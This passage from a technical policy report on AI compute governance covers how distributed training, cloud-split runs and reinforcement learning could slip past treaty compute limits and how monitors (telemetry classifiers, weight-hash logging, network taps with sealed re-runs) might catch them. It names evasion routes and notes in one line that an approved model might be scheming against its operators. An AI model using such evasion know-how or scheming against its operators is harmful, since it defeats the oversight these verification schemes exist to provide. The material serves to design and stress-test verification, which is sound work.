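Large data centres can also train a model together. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites a study by Sevilla and Troynikov that found it feasible to join 23 of them with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts, so developers might link sites this way simply because no single site had enough power.

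### How DiLoCo reduces traffic

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) developed at Google DeepMind. Each site holds a copy of the model, and training proceeds in rounds:

1. All sites start with the same weights. Each takes *H* training steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others.
2. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved since the start of the round.
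3. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
4. A second update rule applies the average to the shared weights, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds. The sites then start again from the result.

If the model has *P* weights, each taking up *b* bytes, and a step lasts *t* seconds, each site has to send data at an average rate of

*R* = *Pb* ÷ (*H* × *t* × *c*),

where *c* is the factor by which the site compresses its changes. In the earlier example of DeepSeek-R1, synchronising at every step took 134 gigabytes per second. With *H* = 500, the rate falls to 268 megabytes per second. Hundredfold compression would reduce it to 2.7 megabytes (21 megabits) per second, less than the average American household's upload speed.

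Each site still has to hold a complete copy of the model. At 16 bytes per weight, R1 would fill the memory of about 134 H100s, whereas 16 H100s could hold a model with about 80 billion weights.

Training is modestly less effective when clusters synchronise less often. Douillard and colleagues found that, for a model with 150 million weights, synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 cut traffic twentyfold and raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by only 2.9%. Rahman models the share of computation that remains useful as 1 − *α* log₁₀ *H*, where *H* is the number of local steps between synchronisations and *α* is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion weights. By that formula, synchronising every 50 steps wastes about 8% of the computation, and synchronising every 500 wastes about 13%.

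Adding copies makes training less efficient. In Douillard and colleagues' tests, going from 8 copies to 64 used eight times as much computation but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Rahman, citing experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), reports that this loss of efficiency shrinks as models grow.

The original DiLoCo method reduces total traffic but still sends it in bursts, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor detected. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends one part of the model at a time while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also removes the need for sites to wait for one another. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, and a group of chips that has fallen behind catches up later. With eight groups, the method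 matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion weights.

Companies have good reasons to use such methods openly. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, Decoupled DiLoCo kept the chips doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. It can also combine different generations of chips. If developers adopt it for reliability, light traffic between groups of chips will be weaker evidence that a site isn't training, and using it won't suggest that a developer is hiding something.

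### The largest runs so far

The table lists the largest well-documented runs by four organisations. The totals follow the 6*PD* rule.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Groups of chips | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Decoupled DiLoCo test | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 8 | 3 × 10²² |
| Prime Intellect, INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 | 6 × 10²² |
| Nous Research, Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | – | 2.9 × 10²³ |
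| Covenant AI, Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 at a time | 4.8 × 10²³ |

Google's run tested the method with simulated hardware failures, while the other three ran over the internet. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called Consilience the largest distributed pretraining run ever, a record that Covenant-72B broke in March 2026. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a far larger model on the network that produced Covenant-72B, but these plans don't show that the method works at that size.

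Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that anyone with eight B200s could join. At least 70 participants contributed at some point. Each site trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values in its update. This made the update about 146 times smaller. Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips spent about 94.5% of their time training.

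The reported connection limits, 110 megabits per second for sending and 500 for receiving, are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. At those speeds, sending a compressed update of about 2 gigabytes would take 145 seconds, and receiving the other sites' updates would take eight to ten minutes. The numbers roughly fit if the limits applied to each of a site's eight chips. In that case, the run showed that training works over fast business connections, but not that it works over household ones.

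Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four answers. *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that Covenant-72B would have been pleasing in 2023 or 2024 but was rather old-fashioned by 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in 2025, with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 140 times as much as Covenant-72B. The newest frontier models have probably used even more.

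Even a moderately large conventional cluster can do more computation than the internet training runs have used. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, finished pretraining a model on 18 trillion tokens on 5 November 2026. The model uses 23 billion weights per token (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 put the planned total at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 11 NVIDIA racks, which hold 792 chips (2026, *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程*). In under three months, those chips therefore did more than five times the computation used to train Covenant-72B. A developer able to hide a cluster of that size would have little reason to spread its training over the internet.

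### Rahman's simulator

Rahman examines what a well-funded developer could achieve without any cluster above the draft treaty's limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe the study as a test of whether regulators could exempt chips from monitoring because they have only internet-grade links. Each simulated site has at most 16 H100-equivalents and a connection of 100 megabits per second. The simulation allows up to 740 days of training because Rahman expects a treaty to slow progress enough that a long run would not become obsolete.

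The simulator starts with the total computation and subtracts losses from infrequent synchronisation, compression and the number of copies. The number of copies usually causes the largest loss, leaving between 15% and 90% of the computation useful. The simulator also adjusts for model size, because small sites can't hold large models, so a big run trains a model that is too small on too much data. The last column shows how much computation would produce an equally good model in a single cluster if the developer could choose the best model size.

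| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent at the best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, draft treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The result for the draft treaty is the most reliable, since it requires only two sites and about twice the computation used to train Covenant-72B. It also depends little on DiLoCo, because a single permitted site using faster 8-bit arithmetic would nearly reach the treaty's limit in two years.

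The results for larger training runs are much less certain. Rahman fitted the main losses to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. The simulator also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of fresh text. Rahman considers the general finding robust but sees substantial uncertainty above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Two of the paper's conclusions are overstated. Rahman writes that distributed training could match current frontier models, but the largest run in the table is equivalent to less than a third of GPT-5's computation. Rahman also says that the simulated developers would still exceed the thresholds by wide margins in six months. The listed designs use the full two years, however, and the two-site design would complete only about a third of 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. A developer with only six months would need several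 times as many sites, though reaching the treaty's limit that way might still cost less than $10 million.

An exemption for small sites with slow links would badly weaken a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. It would weaken a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP much less, because a violator would have to buy about 75,000 H100s and secretly run them at thousands of addresses. If the exemption covered clusters of several hundred chips, the violator would need far fewer sites.

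Slow connections raise the cost of distributed training. The hardware for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run costs $13 million with connections of one gigabit per second, $31 million at 100 megabits per second and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second. Rahman nevertheless rejects bandwidth caps because governments could hardly restrict everyone's broadband. That objection doesn't apply to caps that inspectors install inside known data centres.

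Rahman instead recommends adding a memory limit to the treaty's definition of a cluster. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay below 16 H100-equivalents while having three times the memory of 16 H100s. A cluster would then count if it exceeded 16 H100s in either speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes). Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of a secret 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

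### Runs divided among cloud companies

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes "compute structuring", in which a developer rents chips from several cloud companies and divides a run among them so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. The term comes from banking, where criminals split large deposits so that banks won't report them to the authorities.

Suppose cloud companies must report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a customer splits one run across four of them, using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each. The whole run exceeds the threshold by 20%, but each company sees a large and otherwise ordinary job. It knows who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but not what the customer is doing elsewhere.

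Someone has to combine the companies' records to recognise the run. The companies would need to report jobs well below the legal threshold, and to identify the customer's real owner in case the parts were rented under different names. They would also need a method, such as Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier, to tell training from other work.

Splitting a run across several companies gives investigators more chances to notice it, since every part involves training. But if all the companies used the same classifier, a disguise that fooled one would probably fool the rest. Pooled reports from the companies would also miss any part of the run on the developer's own chips or in a country outside the scheme.

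### Costs for small users

Lowering cluster thresholds would affect the most people doing ordinary work. Rahman expects the memory limit to be a light burden because workstations and typical eight-chip servers fall well below it. Servers with eight H100s do, at 640 gigabytes, but by Rahman's figures, eight of NVIDIA's next-generation chips have about 1,536 gigabytes and the speed of 18 H100s, which exceeds both limits. Under the draft treaty, a laboratory with one such server would have to move it to a monitored facility. Rahman's discussion of the burden also mentions 4,000 gigabytes, which is inconsistent with the proposed limit.

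By the same calculation, every site in the Covenant-72B run would have been large enough to fall under the treaty. A threshold that low covers the largest internet run to date, but it also requires inspecting many people who are doing nothing restricted.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for sites. Tracking would be less intrusive, since small owners would register purchases, sales and disposals, and perhaps allow the chips' locations to be verified, but wouldn't have to disclose what they run. Distributed training is inefficient, so a developer who spreads out a run needs more chips and leaves more purchases to trace.

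A registry alone would not stop a developer from training a model across several registered servers. The authorities would still have to add up each owner's chips and investigate unusual collections. Decoupled DiLoCo can combine older chips with newer ones, so a developer could also supplement its registered chips with older ones that nobody had recorded.

The burden of pooled reports depends on the limit they help enforce. To catch a run of 10²⁶ FLOP divided into a hundred parts, cloud companies would have to report jobs of 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, such a job takes about 700,000 H100-hours, far more than most small customers use. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, companies would have to report jobs of 10²² FLOP to catch a run divided the same way. Such a job takes about 7,000 H100-hours, which a research group would reach by renting one eight-chip server for five weeks. Automatic reports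 might take the group little effort, but they would give the authorities a record of much ordinary research.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller, who is more sceptical. He argues that controlling AI computing in general would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. His objection is a serious problem for a treaty with very low limits, but it is less persuasive against a limit near the frontier, where a violator would still need tens of thousands of specialised chips.

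Whistleblower programmes would place almost no burden on small users, and they become more useful when a run is spread across many sites. Hundreds of sites need more people to buy, install and repair equipment, and any of those people could report the run. Rahman rates such programmes as highly effective against companies but weak against states, whose employees are harder for a foreign programme to reach.

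Surprise inspections could help detect distributed training by states. The United States and Russia carried out 18 a year at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. Evidence from one training site could expose the others, but a run using Decoupled DiLoCo would continue without the site inspectors found. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all suspected sites in a coordinated operation.

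## Reinforcement learning: training that consists largely of inference

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to improve a model's reasoning, coding and other skills. The model learns from scores on its own attempts. Most of the chips in an RL run may only generate answers, whereas every site in a distributed pretraining run has to calculate weight updates. A monitor that recognises conventional training could therefore mistake much of an RL run for a chatbot service.

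### One cycle of reinforcement learning

A typical cycle for a language model has five steps:

1. Many chips run the current model on a batch of problems and write several attempts at each. Researchers call these attempts rollouts. To an outside observer, this step looks like the decode stage of inference.
2. Software scores the attempts. A program may compare an answer with the correct one or run the model's code against tests, which ordinary processors can do. If a second neural network does the scoring, its work looks like the prefill stage of inference.
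3. The model, and often an older copy of it, reads the attempts again to calculate how probable each token was. This also looks like prefill.
4. A group of chips runs forward and backward passes on the scored attempts, synchronises gradients and updates the weights. Only this step looks like conventional training.
5. The new weights go to the chips that generate attempts. This looks like an operator loading a model in order to serve it.

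DeepSeek's version of RL compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If attempt *i* receives the score *r*ᵢ, its "advantage" is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

The update makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets four right, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from them, even though the chips still had to generate them.

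Inference is the smaller part of the cycle when measured by arithmetic alone. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per weight, processing it again takes another 2, and the update takes 6. If the developer uses every attempt once, the update accounts for 60% of the total.

But chips generate text inefficiently, so generation takes a larger share of the time than of the computation. According to DeepSeek's figures for V3, a server can generate about 14,800 tokens per second, read 73,700, or update the model on 12,300. At those speeds, generation would take 42% of the servers' time, reading 8% and updating 50%. If only a quarter of the attempts were useful for the update, generation would take 74%. These speeds come from pretraining and from a service for ordinary users, and an RL run with very long attempts would probably generate tokens more slowly.

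### DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2

DeepSeek first applied RL to V3 in an experiment called R1-Zero, which took about 198 hours on 512 H800s. Training R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same number of chips. Preparing data took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to about 147,000, or 5% of the chip-hours used to train V3.

In each cycle of R1-Zero's training, the system generated 8,192 attempts, 16 for each problem, and split them into 16 batches, one for each update. The run had 10,400 updates and therefore 650 cycles, which lasted 18 minutes on average. The stages of a cycle ran one at a time on the same hardware, and the software removed each model from the chips' memory when its stage ended. DeepSeek's figures do not separate the hours spent generating attempts from the hours spent updating the model.

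Without that split, an inspector who knew the exact number of chip-hours still could not tell whether the run was within the draft treaty's separate limit for post-training, 10²³ FLOP. R1-Zero took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips averaged 35% of their theoretical speed, as in V3's pretraining, but 5 × 10²² if they averaged 14%, as when writing answers for users. The drafters would also have to say whether the computation for writing attempts counts towards the limit.

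Prime Intellect, the company behind the INTELLECT-1 internet training run, physically separated the stages in 2025 when it trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Contributors' computers around the world generated the attempts, and a central cluster updated the weights. The company reported using more than four times as much computation for generation as for updates.

Sending about 62 gigabytes of new weights to the contributors took roughly 14 minutes. They kept generating text with weights a couple of updates old instead of waiting for each new version. Prime Intellect could not assume that strangers were running the right model, so it checked their outputs for signs of a substitute. A treaty inspector would need a similar check, but to confirm that a site was not running a model in training.

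### The share of frontier training

R1's 5% is probably far below the current share at leading companies. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that the computing budget for V3.2's post-training, which was mostly RL, exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much computation for RL as for pretraining. Both figures predate the strongest models of late 2026, and two companies are too few to establish a trend.

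A published breakdown could help, but only if it kept RL separate. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing, perhaps every two weeks. One of their examples, with illustrative numbers, assigns 64% to research that makes models more capable and 19% to serving customers, but neither category shows how much of the work is RL. They also define internal inference to include rollouts, along with model evaluations and the company's own coding agents. A company could therefore report a lot of inference and very little training while most of its computing went into an RL run.

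### Power during a run

The published detection studies centre on conventional training, so most claims about power readings during RL are extrapolations from those results. Every few minutes, the chips in a run like R1-Zero would switch between generating text and updating the model. The update stage involves the same backward passes and gradient exchanges as pretraining, so a classifier that reads 30 seconds of telemetry at a time should be able to detect training during that stage. It would probably label the generation stage as inference.

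The alternation might itself be a clue. Some attempts are much longer than others, so chips that finish early may sit idle until the last attempts are done. Power would then fall gradually towards the end of the writing stage and rise when the updates began. A monitor would have to watch for an hour or more to see this pattern repeat. To improve efficiency, a developer can let generators continue with slightly old weights, as Prime Intellect did, which removes most of the waiting.

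Separate generators are harder to recognise because they never run a backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier might correctly identify the generators' workload as inference, but the inspector would learn nothing about the training it supports. Kimpson's current sensor raises an alarm when a chip does undeclared work, but rollouts may not look unusual if the declared work is answering questions with a similar model.

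Generators do differ from a public chatbot in one respect, since their work doesn't follow users' daily routine. DeepSeek's service needed fewer machines at night, but an RL run can keep every generator busy around the clock. A customer's order for a million document summaries can also keep machines busy day and night, so steady demand is at most a reason for an inspector to ask what the work is for.

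### Text out, weights in

Network traffic distinguishes the chips that update the model from those that generate text. The updating chips exchange gradients, as in pretraining, while the generating chips need only send out text. If R1-Zero's attempts had averaged 10,000 tokens, a cycle would have produced about 82 million tokens. At two bytes per token, all 512 chips together would have sent out 164 megabytes every 18 minutes, or 0.15 megabytes per second. The cap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose for a single two-chip server is more than six times that rate.

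Weight transfers are more distinctive because RL generators need new weights throughout the run, while a chatbot service can load a model once and use it for weeks. The table shows how long one transfer would take under the three network caps discussed earlier. R1 takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight. The last column is for LoRA fine-tuning, assuming the added weights equal 0.1% of R1's total and take two bytes each.

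| Cap | All of R1 | All of INTELLECT-2 | Added weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 kB/s | 62 days | 6 days | 3 hours |
| 1 MB/s | 8 days | 17 hours | 22 minutes |
| 125 MB/s | 89 minutes | 8 minutes | 11 seconds |

R1-Zero replaced its generators' weights every 18 minutes on average, so either of the two stricter caps would severely disrupt a run that sent full copies of a model that size. A run that sent only added weights could continue at close to its normal pace under a cap of 1 megabyte per second, though a large RL run under such a cap might learn less well than these calculations suggest.

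Fast incoming connections for loading models could undo this protection even if outgoing connections stayed slow, because RL generators receive large files and send out small ones. The verifier would still have to check which weights were coming in. Allowing high-quality video as input would create a similar problem, since the connection could carry weights instead.

If updating and generating take place in the same cluster, none of this traffic has to leave the building. A tap on the outside connection would then show no regular weight transfers, so the inspector would have to measure traffic between the groups of chips inside.

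### Inference that feeds later training

In RL, a model's outputs are used to train it within minutes or hours. Other inference contributes to training much later, perhaps at another company. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* distinguishes inference during deployment, which gives users better answers, from inference during post-training, which improves the next model. It mentions suggestions that OpenAI used many runs of its o1 model to help train the later o3. Chips running o1 for that purpose would have done the same kind of work as chips running it for customers.

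Distillation means training one model on another's answers. In a well-documented case, DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 samples, most of them generated with R1's help. Even if the samples averaged 10,000 tokens, they would total 8 billion, or about a twentieth of what DeepSeek's service generated for users on one day in February 2025. Training the largest of the six, with 70 billion weights, would then take about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per pass through the data, a third of the level at which the draft treaty requires approval. Regulators who limit compute without counting the first model's contribution could therefore badly underestimate what the second can do.

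Distillation does not require the cooperation of the company that runs the first model. A customer could buy ordinary answers and train on them elsewhere, and power and network measurements at the data centre would not distinguish that customer's requests from anyone else's. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) lists better ways to limit the gains from distillation as an open research problem. The existing proposals it refers to include monitoring what users ask and refusing requests in high-risk fields. Both depend on the content of conversations, which chip measurements are supposed to leave private.

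AI agents that do research are further removed from training. A coding agent might write a faster training program or choose the next experiment without any change to its own weights, and its output could be a few pages of code. An inspector who verified every token would know which model wrote the code but would still need to find out who used it and for what.

Dean and Larsen's scheme would log each job's chip-hours, user, model and data, and separately record whether an inference job feeds into training. It would also record the AI research jobs that internal agents launch. Some business customers have contracts under which the company keeps no transcripts, so auditors would have less evidence about those customers' work.

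They do not think the basic version of this scheme could withstand serious attempts to cheat, but they argue that extra auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to check a company's promise to move most of its computing from research to serving customers. It would not be accurate enough to enforce a strict ban, because 6% of the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days at 40% utilisation.

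### Why "approved models only" is a stricter rule

A site that only generates outputs for an RL run can obey a rule against training, because its chips never calculate an update. But as soon as it loads weights from the run, it breaks a rule that only approved, unchanging models may run, since nobody has approved that version of the model.

The first rule is weak if even a small share of the world's chips escapes monitoring. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy scenarios, gives 0.1% as the optimistic end of its range for the unmonitored share. That would be about 20,000 of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted. If those 20,000 chips did the updating, they could use the output of more than 80,000 monitored chips at INTELLECT-2's ratio of generation to updating.

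To enforce the second rule, the verifier needs a list of permitted weights and a way to confirm that each site loaded only those weights and used them to produce its outputs. Operators could supply proofs like those in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which show that a particular model produced a particular response. But such a proof does not account for the rest of the chip's time, so the verifier also needs to rule out undeclared work on the same hardware. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, which develops verification hardware, lists "only inference" and the identity of the model as separate claims to verify.

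The list would also burden honest companies. They frequently release corrected versions of their models, and many let customers fine-tune a model for their own use. Each version has different weights. The parties could approve new versions quickly, but they might then approve the next stage of an RL run, mistaking it for an ordinary correction. A long delay would be safer, but users would have to wait for security fixes.

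Even perfect enforcement would not stop distillation or research agents, because an approved model can write training data without being modified. To stop those uses, a state would need to restrict what people ask the model to do or where its answers go.

### Whether to start with inference

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends a deal between the United States and China to avoid a race to AI far smarter than humans. Under the deal, several companies would develop more capable models slowly, and AI research would be public. According to *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026), the scenario's verification plan starts with inference only and adds verified training later.

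Lui defines inference-only verification as confirming that monitored chips run only inference from permitted models, so it corresponds to the stricter of the two rules. The alternative is to check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP, which she calls "arguably more technically demanding". The verifier has to examine a training run closely enough to tell whether it is legal, whereas under a complete pause any training run is a violation.

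Starting with inference would also make a pause less disruptive. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) points out that the tools are not ready, so a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With working tools, the data centres could resume serving users. David, who writes as a non-expert, thinks this would make a treaty more likely. Governments do seem likely to resist an agreement that switched off services used by more than a billion people.

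*Notes on software based compute usage verification* describes a similar motivation, that a pause might need less political will if inference-only verification were available, but its author doubts that this justifies the research and suggests a simpler solution. The essay also sets aside the possibility that the permitted model is itself dangerous. If a model already in use were scheming against its operators, verifying that it was the approved one would not stop it.

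Lui objects to putting most of the field's technical and political effort into this one approach, but she does not consider it useless or argue for turning straight to training instead. Her distinction does point to a serious drawback of neglecting the second kind of verification, because the parties could then enforce only a complete pause. If they later wanted to allow safety research that involved training, or a cautious return to larger models, they would have no tested way to check it.

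One reply is to work in stages. A comment on the post *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. Auditors could test a model for prohibited abilities before it is added to the approved list. An audit would not reveal a model that the developer kept secret, and it might miss an ability that the auditors did not know how to elicit. The post itself warns that checking only totals, such as the division between training and inference, would not be enough.

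RL is a test of whether even the first stage would work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that limits on communication might barely slow it. The essay names three measures and expects any one of them to make training with current algorithms impractical:

- accounting for more than 95% of the monitored chips' computation or memory
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes
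- re-running outputs accurately enough that hidden data could make up less than 0.01% of the traffic

When the essay first appeared, its author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds. According to a later note, the first and third are probably workable. Wiping looks harder, since an initial test by Amodo Design took about 24 hours for one rack. The author expects the thresholds to become less reliable if AI systems quickly discover better training methods.

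Another objection is that if an agreement collapsed, the owners of computing could quickly redirect it to research. Larsen cites Tom Davidson, who for this reason calls the large stock of computing under Plan A "dry tinder". Inference-only verification would be especially exposed to this risk because it lets data centres keep running and perhaps expand. Larsen is interested in a version that limits the amount of computing instead, which he thinks would be easier to enforce.

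Some of the AI Futures Project's own staff now propose a different first step. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that outside auditors check how companies divide their computing between AI research, safety research and customers. Companies could keep training during these audits. Lifland argues that nearly any limit short of switching off the chips needs such accounting, because the obvious way to cheat is to do prohibited work on computing that nobody effectively monitors.

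Which of these tools to develop first therefore depends on the agreement. Inference-only verification fits a complete pause if it includes the list of approved models and accounts for nearly all the computing. It does not fit the draft treaty as written, which permits smaller training runs. Under that treaty, inspectors would need a way to verify training from the first day, or would have to confine it to separate sites and watch those much more closely.

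## Recording a cluster's traffic and re-running samples of its work

To enforce a list of approved models or a limit on training, an inspector needs to know which model a chip ran and what it calculated. Power use and traffic volume are side effects of that work, and an operator may be able to fake them. Some researchers propose instead that operators keep a record of the work that they can't alter afterwards. Inspectors could then re-run random samples of the recorded work.

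### Fingerprints of the weights

Shavit designed a system of this kind in 2023 to check training runs. It has five steps:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, software built into the chip pauses it briefly and copies the slice of the model's weights in its memory.
2. The software calculates a hash of the copy and stores it where the operator can't change it. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Anyone who has the data can calculate it again, but nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the data.
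3. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved at intervals.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. For each hash, the operator has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The two sides check it on a sealed cluster that both of them trust.

The slice on one chip contains millions or billions of numbers, and the run's data, settings and random seed determine them almost exactly. Shavit thinks it would probably be very hard to invent a different run that ended in the same numbers, but offers no proof.

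As in proof-of-learning, inspectors would repeat only a few segments of the run. They would train for *k* steps from the saved weights *W*ᵢ and compare their result, *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ, with the weights in the operator's record, *W*ᵢ₊ₖ. They would accept the segment if ‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < *ε*, where *ε* is a small allowance for hardware noise. Other researchers have already forged records that pass the original version of this test. A treaty violator would have an advantage over those researchers because it would know the true transcript and might spend more on the forgery than on the training itself.

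Shavit suggests two defences. Every run would have to start from weights produced by a known random procedure, so that an operator couldn't declare one long run as several short ones. The operator would also commit to its data and settings before training began, when it couldn't yet know which weights the chips would log. The second defence is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data during the run.

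### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a secret run uses a share *p* of an operator's chips. The chance that *n* randomly chosen chips include at least one of them is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1%, a 95% chance of detection requires *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 chips. This number is practically the same whether the operator has 100,000 chips or a million.

A FLOP limit is harder to enforce on a large operator, because a forbidden run uses a smaller share of its chips. At full theoretical speed, 386 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. Inspectors would need to check 77 chips that month at a site with 10,000 H100s, but about 7,800 at a site with a million.

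Shavit's own formula also allows for chips that took part in the run but logged no snapshots. If chips log one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that trains for a month has a 95% chance of logging at least one, which raises the number of inspections from 299 to 314. A snapshot is incriminating only if the run had already passed the limit when the chip took it. Shavit therefore promises to detect only runs of at least twice the limit, and inspectors would have to set a lower threshold to catch smaller violations.

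Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could check enough chips each year to have a 90% chance of detecting a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit's estimate assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Epoch AI now counts twice as many frontier chips, so if their average speed were the same, roughly twice as many inspectors would be needed.

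### Taps on the cables

In Shavit's system, the chips have to do the logging, which is a problem for older hardware and for states that distrust the manufacturer. Naci Cankaya of MIRI would instead record traffic on the network cables. Cankaya describes the whole design in a working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, and invites experts to find mistakes in it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies the recording device.

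For a chatbot query, the process would work like this:

1. The query enters a group of servers through a cable with a network tap, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap hashes everything that passes, without interpreting it.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data, along with a list of which job each stretch of hashes belongs to.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to bring the matching data into a sealed facility on its own site. If the data is missing or gives a different hash, the operator has failed the check.
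4. Computers in the facility repeat the declared calculation and compare the results.
5. The facility releases only what the two sides agreed on in advance, such as the hashes it checked and whether they passed.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The verifier's tap sends its hashes through an optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused so that the same light enters both. The operator can see every bit the tap sends, and so can recalculate the hashes. Inside the sealed facility, at least three sets of computers run each check, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Nothing leaves the facility unless their results match.

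Re-running a large model quickly requires AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Cankaya proposes that a much simpler device send the inputs to such a chip but withhold the result the operator claimed. Without access to that result, a sabotaged chip couldn't fake a match.

An operator might also hide messages in how it sends data. For instance, the choice of port number can carry about 15 bits per connection. Cankaya and colleagues' device would overwrite such fields with random values that both sides helped to generate, and would send packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carried as little information as possible.

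### What a re-run establishes

If an operator says that an approved model wrote an answer, the facility loads the approved weights, enters the recorded prompt and checks whether the model gives the same answer. A match is strong evidence that the approved model ran. But two versions of a model can give the same short answer, so Cankaya suggests also recording hashes of some intermediate values, which would differ even after a small change to the weights.

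The same check separates inference from training. An answer depends only on the prompt and a fixed set of weights, and the facility has both. A training step starts from weights that earlier steps have changed and produces new weights, so an operator couldn't pass it off as an answer from an approved model. The operator would have to declare the step as training or be left with traffic it couldn't explain. If the step were declared, the facility could repeat it and examine the data and the amount of computation.

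A re-run would also expose reinforcement-learning chips that had loaded unapproved weights, but it wouldn't expose an approved model that was writing training data for a different one. To detect that, the facility would have to examine the content of the answers, and Cankaya proposes using AI "inspector agents" to do this. These agents could also recheck old records when better software became available, so an operator considering cheating would have to worry about future tests as well as current ones.

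The sampling formula applies here too. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one. In February 2025, 0.1% of DeepSeek's daily output was 168 million tokens, or about 340 megabytes of text. That is far too little to hold a large model's weights, but it could contain a great deal of research or propaganda.

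### Whether totals would be enough

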